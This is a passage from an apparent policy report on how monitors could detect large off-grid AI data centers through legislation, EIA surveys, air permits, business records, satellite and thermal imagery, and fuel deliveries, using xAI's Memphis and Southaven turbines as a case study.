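Most of the federal measures of 2026 are about electricity bills. In the March Ratepayer Protection Pledge, technology companies promised to pay their share of the cost of powering data centers. An off-grid site is an easy way to keep this promise, since it adds no load to the grid that other customers would have to help pay for.

The DATA Act would free off-grid suppliers from utility regulation. Representative Nick Begich of Alaska introduced the House version of the bill. Must Read Alaska's *Begich Introduces Companion Bill to Meet Data Center Energy Demands* quotes him as saying that it would allow "fully self-contained, 'grid-of-one' power systems" that don't strain local utilities.

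The *GRID Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would have a similar effect by burdening grid-connected sites. For ten years after it became law, the owner of any existing data center that takes power from the grid would have to request a "Zero Rate Effect Certificate". The government would then study who pays for the site's connection and how much the site adds to peak demand. A fully islanded data center would not need the certificate, so the studies would cover only sites that already have grid records. Congress Docket's summary of what appears to be the same bill, S. 3852, also describes public reports of land bought or leased for data centers, which would cover off-grid sites as well.

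The Ratepayer Protection Act, another bill meant to keep data centers from raising household bills, has advanced further. A House committee approved it on July 21 (Davidson, 2026, *House committee approves data center energy bill*).

FERC has been working on rules for connecting large loads to the transmission system, but any final rule is unlikely to add records of a site that never connects. In May, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act of 2026*, which would require FERC to issue a final rule. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* covers at least one decision FERC has already made on data center connections.

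The EIA's planned survey of data centers could reach islanded sites because it starts from the computing equipment rather than the power supply. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked for mandatory reporting in March, partly to check whether companies were keeping their promises on costs (Senator Warren's office, *Warren, Hawley Lead Bipartisan Push For Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The day before they announced their request, the EIA (2026) had launched three pilot surveys of energy sources and electricity use, covering 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. The EIA confirmed in a letter to Warren that the pilots were voluntary, and each company had to describe only one data center. Senator Warren's office (2026) said the agency planned a mandatory national survey once the pilots ended, by September 30 at the latest.

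On November 27 the EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover every data center designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment, an estimated 1,400 respondents. The reference cluster is about 140 times that minimum, so the survey would cover it with or without a grid connection. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling also counts, according to 商傳媒. The survey would start in 2027 and collect data for the year before. The notice doesn't state whether companies would have to answer.

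The EIA survey would improve national figures on off-grid electricity use, but it would be of limited help to a regulator looking for an undeclared cluster. The EIA would publish only aggregate results, under a confidentiality law that restricts the data to statistical use, so no one outside the agency could see an individual site's form. The agency also has to know that a data center exists before it can send a form, and an islanded site won't be on any utility's customer list.

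A broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, would add computing loads to Form EIA-861. Utilities and other power sellers currently fill in that form, so a cluster that buys nothing from a utility could still be missing from the records unless the EIA also sends the form to data centers. The bill would also make pipelines and transmission lines easier to build, which could help both off-grid and connected data centers. Congress approved it on December 1 (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*), and a day later it was on its way to President Trump for signature (Patel, 2026, *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump*).

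| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it record an islanded cluster? |
|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Voluntary; dates from March | No |
| 50 MW large-load registry | FERC has approved it | No |
| NERC standards for computing loads | Awaiting a decision by FERC | No |
| Form EIA-872 | Open for comment until January 26, 2027 | Yes, if the EIA knows of the site; results public only in aggregate |
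| Computing loads on Form EIA-861 | Passed Congress; awaiting signature | Depends on who has to file |
| DATA Act | Introduced | No |
| GRID Act | Introduced | Possibly, through reports of land purchases |

### What business records still reveal

A large off-grid cluster also involves real estate, construction and usually borrowing. Project Jupiter, the Stargate campus in New Mexico, shows how much a monitor could learn from the resulting paperwork without any grid records. Doña Ana County approved $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds and a 30-year property tax abatement for the project. Governments use such bonds to pass tax advantages to private developers, and must approve them publicly. Thomas points out that the amount exceeds New Mexico's annual economic output, which rules out an ordinary warehouse or factory.

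The bond approval shows where the project is and that it is enormous, but not how many chips it will have, because the amount is a ceiling on what the developer may finance and isn't tied to a quantity of equipment. Other business records narrow the range. Oracle's deal with Bloom Energy identifies the customer, the type of generator and the generating capacity, from which a monitor could estimate the load after allowing for spare units. Satellite images help with timing. Thomas found that the buildings had not begun to rise by April 2026, which made the developers' 2027 target look doubtful.

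Contracts can show when a cluster will start. Microsoft's deal with Nebius in New Jersey divides the computing capacity into nine deliveries, seven of which depend on the on-site gas plant. A monitor who learns that the plant is late can conclude that most of the cluster is late too. Thomas and his colleagues at Cleanview look for this kind of detail in securities filings, where public companies have to disclose important deals.

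The number of these records depends on what the developer wants from others. A company leaves far fewer of them if it pays cash for its land, asks for no tax relief, builds in an existing industrial park and has no public investors. Few commercial developers would give up a 30-year tax abatement to avoid attention, but a government building its own cluster might not need one.

Business records are also much harder to search than energy records. A monitor can sort Form EIA-860 by size, fuel and starting date and get a national list of new gas plants in an afternoon. County bond approvals, land deeds and siting applications are spread across hundreds of offices, often filed under the name of a holding company. These records are very useful once a monitor suspects a particular site, but they are a poor way to find one.

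## What do air permits reveal, and when are they missing?

An off-grid gas plant has no utility to report it, but the US Clean Air Act requires developers to get a permit before they build a large source of air pollution, whether or not it connects to the grid. In the United States, the permit file is a monitor's best substitute for an interconnection request. It usually contains the plant's location, equipment and maximum emissions, and it often becomes public months before the plant starts running. The biggest known gap in these records is turbines on trailers. Mississippi let xAI run dozens of them without a permit.

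### Who needs a permit

State agencies issue most air permits under EPA-approved plans. The requirements depend on a plant's "potential to emit", the pollution it could release in a year if it ran as much as its equipment and permit allow. In areas that meet federal air quality standards, a gas turbine plant is a major source if it could emit at least 250 tons a year of NOx or another regulated pollutant. The developer of a major source must model the plant's effect on the surrounding air and install the best available pollution controls. Mississippi must also open the application to public comment. The NAACP summarizes these rules in its *Complaint* (2026) against xAI over the company's turbines in Southaven, Mississippi.

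Plants below the threshold are minor sources, and states have considerable freedom in how they regulate them, as the EPA explains in the Federal Register (2026). Mississippi still requires a permit before construction, unless the source is on a list of exemptions that includes recreational heaters and mobile sources.

The reference cluster could fall into either class. The NAACP estimates that 27 of xAI's turbines, with a combined capacity of 495 MW, could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year. At the same rate, the cluster's 260 MW of generators could emit almost 900 tons. A catalytic system that removes NOx from the exhaust might bring the total below the 250-ton threshold. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) sets a limit of 25 parts per million for many turbines with ordinary combustion controls, and 5 for large, heavily used ones that also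 have a catalytic system. A cut from 25 to 5 would reduce the cluster's emissions to about 180 tons. An operator can also stay under the threshold by accepting a binding limit on hours or emissions, which makes the plant a "synthetic minor" source.

The difference matters to a monitor because the public may soon see less of the minor-source process. In July 2026 the EPA proposed to end the federal requirement for public participation in these permits. *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision* (Rives, 2026) reports that the agency was finalizing the plan at the end of August and that each state would then decide whether to take comments. Sierra Club's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026) adds that many data centers hold several minor-source permits, which can obscure the combined pollution from a group of sites. A monitor would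 have to find all the permits and add them up.

### From an equipment list to a number of chips

An applicant for an air permit must estimate the plant's emissions, which depend on the type and number of generators and how long they will run. Thomas found that air permits often list turbine models and capacities that developers leave out of press releases. Cleanview used these details to trace which equipment developers were installing at each site. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the largest AI data centers, also uses permits, along with satellite images and company statements.

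One of the permits Cleanview obtained is for the Goodnight campus in Texas, which the developer Crusoe is planning with Google. It covers 20 turbines, and Thomas puts the plant's capacity at 933 MW. Thirteen of the turbines come from ProEnergy, which rebuilds old Boeing 747 engines as 50 MW generators. Those add up to 650 MW, so the other seven must average about 40 MW.

To estimate the site's load, a monitor must guess how many of the turbines are spares. Thomas writes that data centers typically have one or two more units than they need. But Stargate Frontier's generating capacity will be 1.84 times the load of its computing equipment, and at that ratio Goodnight's turbines would support only about 506 MW of computing equipment, or 542 MW with cooling. The table below converts each load into chips, using the reference cluster's 1.5 kW per H100 and the Meta data center's 150 MW for 83,000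 GB200s.

| Assumption about spares at Goodnight | Site load | If all chips are H100s | If all chips are GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One spare turbine | 886 MW | 590,000 | 490,000 |
| Two spare turbines | 840 MW | 560,000 | 465,000 |
| Same ratio as Stargate Frontier | 542 MW | 360,000 | 300,000 |

The permit is therefore consistent with 300,000 to 590,000 chips. The range is wider for computing capacity, from about 360,000 H100-equivalents to almost 1.2 million, because GB200s do twice as much computing with the same power. Any grid power at the site would raise these numbers. The plant may never serve the campus, since Google hasn't publicly committed to buying its power.

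Even the capacity of a known turbine can be uncertain. The NAACP took its list of 27 turbines from emails between xAI's consultant and the state regulator. Fourteen produce 13 MW each, nine produce 25 MW and four produce 22 MW, for a total of 495 MW. Thomas gives higher ratings for what appear to be the same models, 16.5 MW for the smallest and 35 MW for most of the others. His ratings bring the total to about 676 MW, over a third more. A turbine's output depends on its version and on conditions such as air temperature, so the capacity in a permit is a better guide than the manufacturer's advertised figure.

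Emission limits are also a clue to how much a plant will run. Most turbines at AI sites are in the EPA's medium class, which covers roughly 5 to 87 MW at 35% efficiency. Under the 2026 standards, a new permanent turbine in this class can emit up to 25 parts per million (ppm) of NOx only if it runs at no more than 45% of its capacity over a year. Above that, the limit is 15 ppm. A permit limit of 25 ppm therefore suggests backup power, while 15 ppm fits a plant that runs around the clock, although a state may set a stricter limit for its own reasons.

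### How much warning a permit gives

Developers need the permit before construction, so a monitor can learn of a plant from its permit file long before there is anything to photograph. Mississippi held a public hearing in February 2026 on xAI's proposed permanent plant in Southaven, and issued the permit on March 10 (NAACP, 2026). xAI planned 41 turbines for the plant and puts its capacity at 1.2 GW. Court documents in June gave early 2027 as the completion date, so anyone who followed the hearing had almost a year's notice of the plant's expected completion.

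Many permits are premature warnings, since far more plants have permits than are under construction. A monitor would need other evidence, such as equipment orders or satellite images, to decide which permits deserve attention.

The EPA may also shorten the warning that air permits give. In May it proposed a new definition of when construction begins, which would let developers build non-emitting parts of a site before they have a permit, according to Gibson Dunn's *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process* (2026). E&E News' *EPA plan would let work start on data centers, power plants* quotes the agency as saying that developers would do so at their own financial risk. The buildings that house the chips emit nothing, so they might qualify. Satellite images could then reveal some sites before the permits do.

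### The dispute over turbines on trailers

xAI has run a second set of turbines in Southaven with no air permit. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told the company that it didn't need one for turbines that were "mobile", because they sat on trailers, and "temporary", because they would run for less than 12 months. xAI went from 18 of these turbines to 69 in about a year. Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026) reports that the company gave the state no prior notice as it added more, and that the agency said it didn't have to.

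xAI relies on the state's exemption for mobile sources and on the regulator's advice. It also argues that the Clean Air Act gives states the main responsibility for carrying out federal air standards, as Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* describes. On this view, a private group shouldn't be able to sue a company for doing what its regulator allowed. There is a practical case for an exemption too, which the EPA has acknowledged: getting a permit can take longer than the temporary need for power lasts.

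The NAACP replies that a turbine on a trailer is still stationary. Federal standards define a stationary turbine as one that doesn't move itself and isn't meant to be moved while it works, and add that it may be "mounted on a vehicle for portability". None of the 15 exemptions on Mississippi's list is based on how long a source will operate. The plaintiffs also point to the turbines' size. Each one weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. In Southaven, xAI put the turbines on concrete pads and installed transformers, gas lines and power lines, even though the turbines are supposed to leave within a year.

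The regulator has since undermined its own argument that the turbines are temporary. On July 30, 2026, it agreed to let 13 of them run past the 12-month deadline, three by up to five months, because the permanent turbines were late.

The EPA's January 2026 rule also supports the NAACP's position. In it, the agency says it has always regulated portable turbines as stationary sources. A portable engine can avoid needing a permit if it counts as a "nonroad engine", a class with its own emission rules. But that class excludes any engine covered by the standards for stationary sources, and those standards cover portable turbines. The EPA doesn't say that every trailer-mounted turbine needs a permit, but it implies that the turbines would be exempt only if it reclassified them as nonroad engines. It declined to do so, partly because the turbines might then have had no emission limits.

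The EPA created a class of temporary turbines, which can stay in one place for up to 24 months. They still have to meet an emission limit, but the operator can keep most of the paperwork on site. The EPA suggests that states streamline the permits further, for instance by automatically approving any operator who meets set conditions. A turbine that stays longer than 24 months loses its temporary status for the whole period, and replacing it with another turbine doesn't restart the 24 months. This limit is too short for many sites that need bridge power, but monitors could have very few records on the sites that do use temporary turbines.

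The EPA may remove the permit requirement. The January rule would exclude portable turbines if the agency adopted nonroad standards for them in a separate rule, according to Clark Hill's *EPA's New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026). On March 31 Aaron Szabo, the head of the EPA's air office, confirmed that the agency was considering treating large on-site generators at data centers as mobile sources, according to Collins and Boudreau's *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet* (2026). Such a policy could extend Mississippi's gap to the whole country.

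### What the court decided in October

The NAACP sued xAI and a subsidiary in April 2026, and in June the Department of Justice asked the court to dismiss the case. A Pentagon official supported the request, saying the US military depends on xAI's Grok model. On October 19, Judge Debra Brown of the federal court in northern Mississippi refused the request. She allowed the government to join the case but not to end it on its own authority, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

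On October 30 she also denied xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan, that the NAACP has the right to sue under the Clean Air Act, and that such lawsuits are constitutional. She accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position but held that the court didn't have to follow that position (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Other developers can therefore no longer assume that a favorable letter from a state agency will protect them from a lawsuit.

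Brown didn't decide whether xAI had broken the law, and didn't order the company to shut down the turbines or pay a fine. Brown was interpreting one state's plan, so courts elsewhere don't have to follow the ruling. xAI has asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). In late November, the October 30 ruling was still the latest event on *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, the case page of Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP.

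Even if xAI lost the NAACP's lawsuit, the penalties might not be large enough to deter others. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation. At that maximum, a single violation would cost the reference cluster about 3% of its estimated daily revenue. The total could be much higher if the court counted each turbine separately, and an order to stop running the turbines would harm xAI far more than a fine.

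### A permit that held up a plant

In other places the permit process has delayed construction. Nebius planned to install 400 MW of gas engines at its data center in Vineland, New Jersey, where it has sold Microsoft 300 MW of computing capacity. Local residents opposed the engines, and Nebius struggled to get an air permit for them. In May 2026 it signed a 10-year agreement with Bloom Energy that begins with 328 MW of fuel cells, about 250 MW of it guaranteed. The companies didn't name the site, but Thomas thinks it is probably Vineland.

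The Bloom agreement gives the size of the plant but not its location. The dispute over the engines indicates the likely location. If Nebius does use fuel cells there, their low emissions could make the plant a minor source, with a less detailed public permit file than the engines would have had.

Vineland also provides a rough check on estimates made from permits. Seven of the nine deliveries to Microsoft depend on the on-site plant. If the deliveries are equal in size, the plant has to power about 230 MW of computing equipment. A monitor who applied Stargate Frontier's ratio to the 400 MW of engines would have come close, with an estimate of 217 MW. Assuming one or two spare engines would have given around 350 MW.

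### Operators without permits

Air permits reveal operators who obey the law in states that enforce it and publish the files. Someone who searched Mississippi's permits in the spring of 2026 would have found the plant that xAI intended to finish the next year, but not the dozens of turbines already running at the same site. A government that builds its own cluster can exempt it from permits or keep the files secret, so a foreign monitor can't rely on them.

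## How were xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven found?

Neighbors and local reporters were the first outsiders to notice xAI's gas turbines. Satellite and aerial photographs then showed how many there were, and thermal images showed that many of them were running. Most of the turbines were missing from permit files, which should have been the first record of them. Because xAI had already announced the project, the case shows much more about how fast outsiders can measure a known site than about how they would find a hidden one.

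xAI, which SpaceX bought in early 2026 and folded into a division called SpaceXAI, has two data centers running in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux factory and has its turbines on the same property. Colossus 2 is in a million-square-foot building that dates from 2023, and its turbines are about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. Because xAI moved into existing buildings, the power equipment was probably the biggest change that anyone could see from outside.

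### Colossus 1

The Memphis chamber of commerce announced the first data center on June 5, 2024, with few details about its power supply. xAI began installing turbines soon afterward. Residents noticed them first, according to *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline from the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP against the company. In a letter, the NAACP (2025) wrote that residents asked the county health department in June whether xAI had applied for an air permit, and the department told them it had no record of one. The NAACP also wrote that 18 turbines were already running that month, but that count may be from a later date.

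In July, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis found the generators in satellite images. Tom's Hardware reports that he first thought xAI couldn't be running the cluster, because the site was drawing only 7 MW from the grid, enough for about 4,000 GPUs. The announced cluster needed more than that, so he inferred that the power must be coming from somewhere else. The images showed 14 mobile generators.

SELC sent the county a records request dated July 19. The county answered on August 1 that it had no construction or operating applications for the address and no notes of meetings about the project. On August 10, the Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) confirmed that the turbines had no air permit. A person close to xAI told the newspaper that the company could run them for 364 days without one, but didn't name the official who had agreed to this.

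SELC made the first careful count in *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024), an August 26 letter to the health department. SELC counted at least 18 turbines in commercial satellite images from the company Planet, and identified four as 16 MW machines by a model name visible from the edge of the property. The other 14 were harder to identify, because the only public claim about their model came from an X user who had also been looking at satellite images. If they produced 2.5 MW each, as that claim implied, the site had about 100 MW in total.

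The NAACP later gave the August figures as 16 turbines and 105 MW. Outsiders had therefore estimated the number of turbines to within two and their capacity to within about 5%, less than three months after the first turbines arrived and without help from xAI or the county.

That count soon became outdated. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines, but it kept installing more and had 35 by March 31, with a combined capacity of 421 MW. The permit application covered fewer than half of them. SELC found the rest on April 9, when it photographed the site from the air with SouthWings, a nonprofit that arranges flights for environmental groups.

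By SELC's account, the mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, responded a few days later that only 15 of the 35 were running. SELC and SouthWings flew over again on April 24 with a thermal camera and reported that more than 30 were running. The evidence for that number is less clear than the evidence for the 35. *Elon Musk’s Nvidia-powered Colossus supercomputer faces pollution allegations from under‐reported power generators*, in Tom's Hardware, noted only eight bright hotspots in the published image, which on their own wouldn't contradict the mayor. SELC may have had better images than the one it published, but it was also preparing to take xAI to court.

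On June 17 SELC gave notice that the NAACP intended to sue, and xAI then removed the turbines that weren't in its permit application. The county approved the other 15 on July 2. Cleanview could find 12 of them in a satellite image from May 2026.

### Southaven

Reporters were already following xAI when it began work on its second site. On June 18, 2025, a Daily Memphian reporter saw dozens of turbines and other energy equipment, apparently not running, in a Southaven field, according to 512 Pixels' *xAI Gathering Turbines for Second Memphis Site, One Mile Outside of City*. In July, an xAI subsidiary bought a former Duke Energy power plant nearby.

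xAI emailed the Mississippi regulator on July 25 and got its exemption four days later, this time in writing. Hardiman reported the decision and the site's address in the Daily Memphian the following week. The first three turbines arrived on August 1, so the public could learn of the plant within days of their arrival, if not before.

When the turbines started running is less certain. Mississippi Today puts it in August, while the NAACP's complaint gives only "on or before October 2025". The best early evidence is a set of images from a SouthWings flight on October 31, which show 18 turbines, at least nine of them hot in thermal images. Neighbors began to complain about noise in November. SELC calls those complaints the first public sign that unpermitted turbines were running in Southaven, and they may well have been, although the thermal images are older.

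By then the regulator had a good record of the site, because xAI's consultant was sending it regular emails. On December 11 the consultant wrote that nine more turbines would arrive within a week, bringing the total to 27. An aerial image from January 3, 2026 shows at least 27.

In late January reporters flew a drone with a thermal camera over the plant. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 of the 27 turbines were running, as judged by several experts who studied the footage. The plant was probably running 15 of the 18 turbines it could use. According to the consultant's email, only the first 18 were operational, and the new ones wouldn't start until xAI had fitted them with pollution controls, which was still unfinished on January 8.

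The NAACP (2026) announced on February 13 that it planned to sue over the 27 turbines, and it sued in April. xAI had added six more in March, according to SELC's timeline, and Cleanview reports that the plaintiffs believed there were 33 when they filed. The regulator then gave the number as 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in a satellite image taken on May 13.

The regulator may have missed some turbines, since xAI didn't have to report new ones in advance, or Cleanview may have included machines that weren't connected yet. In July, Reuters obtained correspondence between regulators and xAI's representatives that also gave the number as 59. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, compares this with the 27 that the company had acknowledged. That figure matched the aerial photographs and was accurate when xAI published it in January, but it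 was out of date six months later.

| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2025 | 3 | Consultant's emails to the regulator (NAACP) |
| October 31, 2025 | 18 | Aerial photograph (NAACP) |
| January 3, 2026 | At least 27 | Aerial photograph (NAACP) |
| April 2026 | 33 | Plaintiffs' estimate (Cleanview) |
| May 2026 | 46 | Regulator's statement (Mississippi Today) |
| May 13, 2026 | About 59 | Satellite image (Cleanview) |
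| July 30, 2026 | 69 | State order (Mississippi Today) |

A count of turbines is only a rough guide to capacity. Cleanview estimated 1.3 GW for the 59 turbines in May, while *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) gives 1.775 GW for the 69 turbines in July. If both were right, the ten new turbines would have to average about 47 MW each, more than almost any trailer-mounted turbine can produce. The two sources probably rate the same turbines differently.

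Cleanview also reports that Colossus 2 houses about 550,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 chips, which can be used to check estimates of chip numbers based on generating capacity. The method used earlier for the Goodnight permit would give about 420,000 chips if xAI had the same proportion of spare capacity as Stargate Frontier, or about 695,000 if it had only two spare turbines. The reported number is near the middle of that range, although some of the chips may not have been running yet.

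xAI has begun shutting off its temporary turbines. On August 31, SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026) reported the first big reduction, which left 58 if xAI added no others. Under the state's schedule, xAI must retire most of them by April 2027 and the last by July 14. A permanent plant will replace them. Ireland's *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (2026) reported that the state permit board upheld the plant's permit for 41 turbines after a hearing on November 9 and 10. Some of the plant's equipment has probably arrived, since Udinmwen's *AI data centres are bringing old aircraft engines back to life* (2026) describes xAI installing eight converted jet engines, the same number as in the permit.

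### How long each discovery took

The table below shows delays from when the first turbines arrived, because it is uncertain when they started running at either site. If the Southaven turbines didn't start until October, the delays there, measured from startup, would be up to three months shorter than those in the table.

| What outsiders learned | Colossus 1 (turbines from June 2024) | Southaven (turbines from August 1, 2025) |
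|---|---|---|
| Turbines were there | June 2024: within weeks | June 18, 2025: six weeks before they reached the plant |
| First good count | August 26, 2024: under 3 months (about 18) | October 31, 2025: 3 months (18) |
| Good count after expansion | April 9, 2025: 10 months (35) | January 3, 2026: 5 months (27) |
| Thermal evidence of running | April 24, 2025: over 10 months (more than 30) | October 31, 2025: 3 months (at least 9) |
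| Thermal evidence from journalists | Late January 2026: over 19 months (some of the 15 permitted turbines) | Late January 2026: 6 months (15) |

The ten-month delays at Colossus 1 had little to do with the technology, since SELC could have hired a plane in the summer of 2024. It had no strong reason to do so until the number of turbines was in dispute. The 35th turbine had been there for at least nine days when SELC photographed it. At Southaven, SELC and its partners knew what to look for, and one flight provided both the count and the thermal evidence.

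Measuring exhaust took much longer to produce results. In August 2025, more than a year after the first turbines arrived, the press reported on a satellite study of nitrogen dioxide over Memphis.

The turbine counts were accurate when made but soon went out of date. xAI added an average of more than one turbine a week at Southaven between August 2025 and July 2026. A monitor who photographed the plant every three months could have been off by a dozen or more turbines, or several hundred megawatts, by the next image. Planet and similar companies photograph most places far more often, so how often a count is updated usually depends on how often someone pays to look at the images.

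### Colossus was never without utility records

Colossus 1 has always had some grid power, so calling xAI's project off-grid is a simplification. In July 2024 the site had 7 or 8 MW from the grid, and its substation could supply up to 50 MW, according to Lockwood. Data Center Dynamics (2024) reported that xAI had asked for 150 MW in total and pledged $24 million for a new substation. The requested total is exactly the load of the reference cluster. The request was public by September, when Michigan Public (2024) quoted the local utility as saying that the site would need 150 MW and a million gallons of water a day.

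The utility's files therefore revealed the planned size of Colossus 1 within months. Its meters would have been misleading, because most of the power came from the turbines:

| Colossus 1 | Grid supply | On-site generators | Grid share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 7 MW | 35 MW | 17% |
| Spring 2025 | 150 MW | 421 MW | 26% |
| May 2026 | 300 MW | 198 MW | 60% |

The 2026 grid figure is Cleanview's estimate. A utility document from May 2025 shows 150 MW in use and a request for another 150 MW, and Cleanview concluded from satellite images that xAI had finished the second substation. Colossus 1 was a typical case of bridge power. A monitor with only meter readings would have seen a small customer in summer 2024 and a very large one less than a year later.

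Colossus 2 comes closer to being off-grid, since Cleanview reports that it has no utility power. But the same document shows that the utility was also studying how to supply this site with between 260 MW and 1.1 GW, although xAI hadn't submitted a final request. That was more than two months before the first turbines reached the Southaven plant. An islanded cluster can therefore appear in utility records even if its developer only asks about a connection, and most developers would ask because grid power is so valuable to them.

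The Daily Memphian reported that the turbines at Colossus 1 burned gas from a main that xAI had built early in the project. Lockwood gives the main's diameter as 16 inches. Memphis Light, Gas and Water, which distributes both gas and electricity in the city, probably supplied the gas. If so, one utility had records of the grid request, the meter readings, the gas and the water.

### What the neighbors heard

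The Southaven plant is hard to see from the ground. Gaffney found black fabric covering the roadside fence, with a thin line of trees behind it and metal stacks rising above. Resident Krystal Polk told Floodlight she had no idea xAI was coming until the fences went up across the street from her house.

The fence did little to block the sound. Gaffney compares the noise inside nearby homes to a plane that is always taking off, and residents told Reuters it was like jet engines. The NAACP's complaint describes a nurse who lives less than a mile away, can hear the turbines indoors, and has worn earplugs to sleep. Other NAACP members in the complaint, who live five miles or more from the plant, worry about the air but don't mention noise. This suggests that the sound is a problem for about a mile and fades well before five.

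Noise reveals that a turbine is running, whereas running and idle turbines look much the same in an ordinary photograph from above. People can also hear it at night and under cloud, without equipment or expertise. But they can't tell from the noise how many turbines there are or what the power is for. Southaven already had a large gas plant, owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority, next to Colossus 2. Residents could connect the new noise to xAI because they knew from the news that the company had moved in.

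Residents also sued in June 2026, according to Mississippi Today. SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI removing temporary turbines from Southaven data center* (2026) describes a suit by residents over noise, which is probably the same one. Such a case can produce evidence that a monitor would otherwise struggle to get, such as sound measurements and operating records.

An operator can make a plant quieter, but building a few miles from the nearest house would be a better way to avoid complaints. xAI has told residents that it is spending millions of dollars on sound walls, silencers and quieter turbines, and that it changes how it runs the plant to reduce noise. Gaffney found that a $7 million sound wall made little difference.

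### A site that everyone was watching

Everyone who counted the turbines already knew where the sites were, so none of these methods discovered an unknown cluster. The chamber of commerce held a press conference about Colossus 1 before the first turbine arrived. For Colossus 2, property records showed that a company linked to xAI bought land in Memphis for almost $80 million in March 2025, and the chamber announced the project that month. xAI also put the name "MACROHARD" on the roof in letters large enough to read in a satellite image.

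The two sites were also unusually open to scrutiny. Floodlight cites a resident's count of at least ten schools within two miles of the Southaven plant, and the nearest homes are within about half a mile. xAI's opponents included national organizations with lawyers, access to aircraft and the legal right to request public records. Musk's fame attracted press coverage. An unknown developer building in an empty part of West Texas would face much less scrutiny.

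A foreign state monitoring a similar site would lack most of the methods that worked in Memphis, because it couldn't request the regulator's emails, fly a light aircraft over the plant or rely on neighbors to complain in public. It would still have satellite images, which worked well here, showing 14 generators in July 2024, at least 18 in August and about 59 in May 2026. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study published by the Federation of American Scientists, also used Colossus as a test case. It found that official timelines, permits and company announcements aren't reliable on their own and that images provide an independent check on them. But the study, like the generator counts, covered a site whose location was public.

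The case may also overstate how much a regulator would notice, even at a famous site. In 2026 xAI applied for permits to build on more land in Southaven, including the site of a $20 billion data center. *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (Rozier, 2026) reports that the Mississippi regulator learned at a meeting in July that the company had already started. Inspectors visited the next day and found that work at the data center site seemed to have begun around the start of the year. xAI told investors that the fines could reach $6.1 million. At the maximum of $25,000 a day, that would cover 244 days of violations, or about four months at each of two sites. During those months the regulator held a packed public hearing on xAI's power plant, issued the plant's permit and answered reporters' questions about the turbines.

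## What do fuel deliveries reveal?

A gas-fired cluster can run without an electric utility, but it needs fuel every day, and only a pipeline can realistically deliver enough for a large one. In the United States, a new pipeline leaves construction records and a cleared strip of land. If it belongs to an interstate system, its operator must also publish how much gas it is scheduled to deliver at each point. A monitor can use those figures to estimate a plant's load more accurately than by counting generators, because the count includes spares that burn no gas. The biggest gap in this data is in Texas, where developers plan the most on-site power and operators of pipelines that stay within the state don't have to publish their flows.

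### A day's fuel for the reference cluster

The reference cluster's turbines need about 430 MW of fuel to produce 150 MW of electricity, because they are 35% efficient. Over a day, they burn about 35,000 million British thermal units (Btu), the unit in which Americans buy and sell gas. At the EIA's figure of just under 1,040 Btu per cubic foot, that is about 34 million cubic feet of gas. If the 35% is a manufacturer's figure, the cluster needs about a tenth more gas, because turbine makers usually calculate efficiency from a lower energy content than gas sellers do.

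Trucks could deliver this much fuel. A tanker holds roughly 10,000 gallons of liquefied natural gas or 8,500 gallons of diesel. Compressed gas takes up more room. *Oracle moves gas by trucks* (Stan, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that one large trailer of compressed gas would supply 100 MW for about 40 minutes.

| Fuel | Truckloads a day, reference cluster | Truckloads a day, 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|
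| Diesel | 30 | 200 |
| Liquefied gas | 40 | 275 |
| Compressed gas | 54 | 360 |

Oracle already supplies data centers with gas by truck. These deliveries kept one of its sites outside Salt Lake City running for more than a year while it waited for a pipeline, and trucked gas now powers early work at Stargate Frontier in Texas. The suppliers compress gas from an existing pipeline into a trailer, drive it for hours and decompress it at the site. Stan reports that the delivered gas costs about four times as much as gas at a major trading hub.

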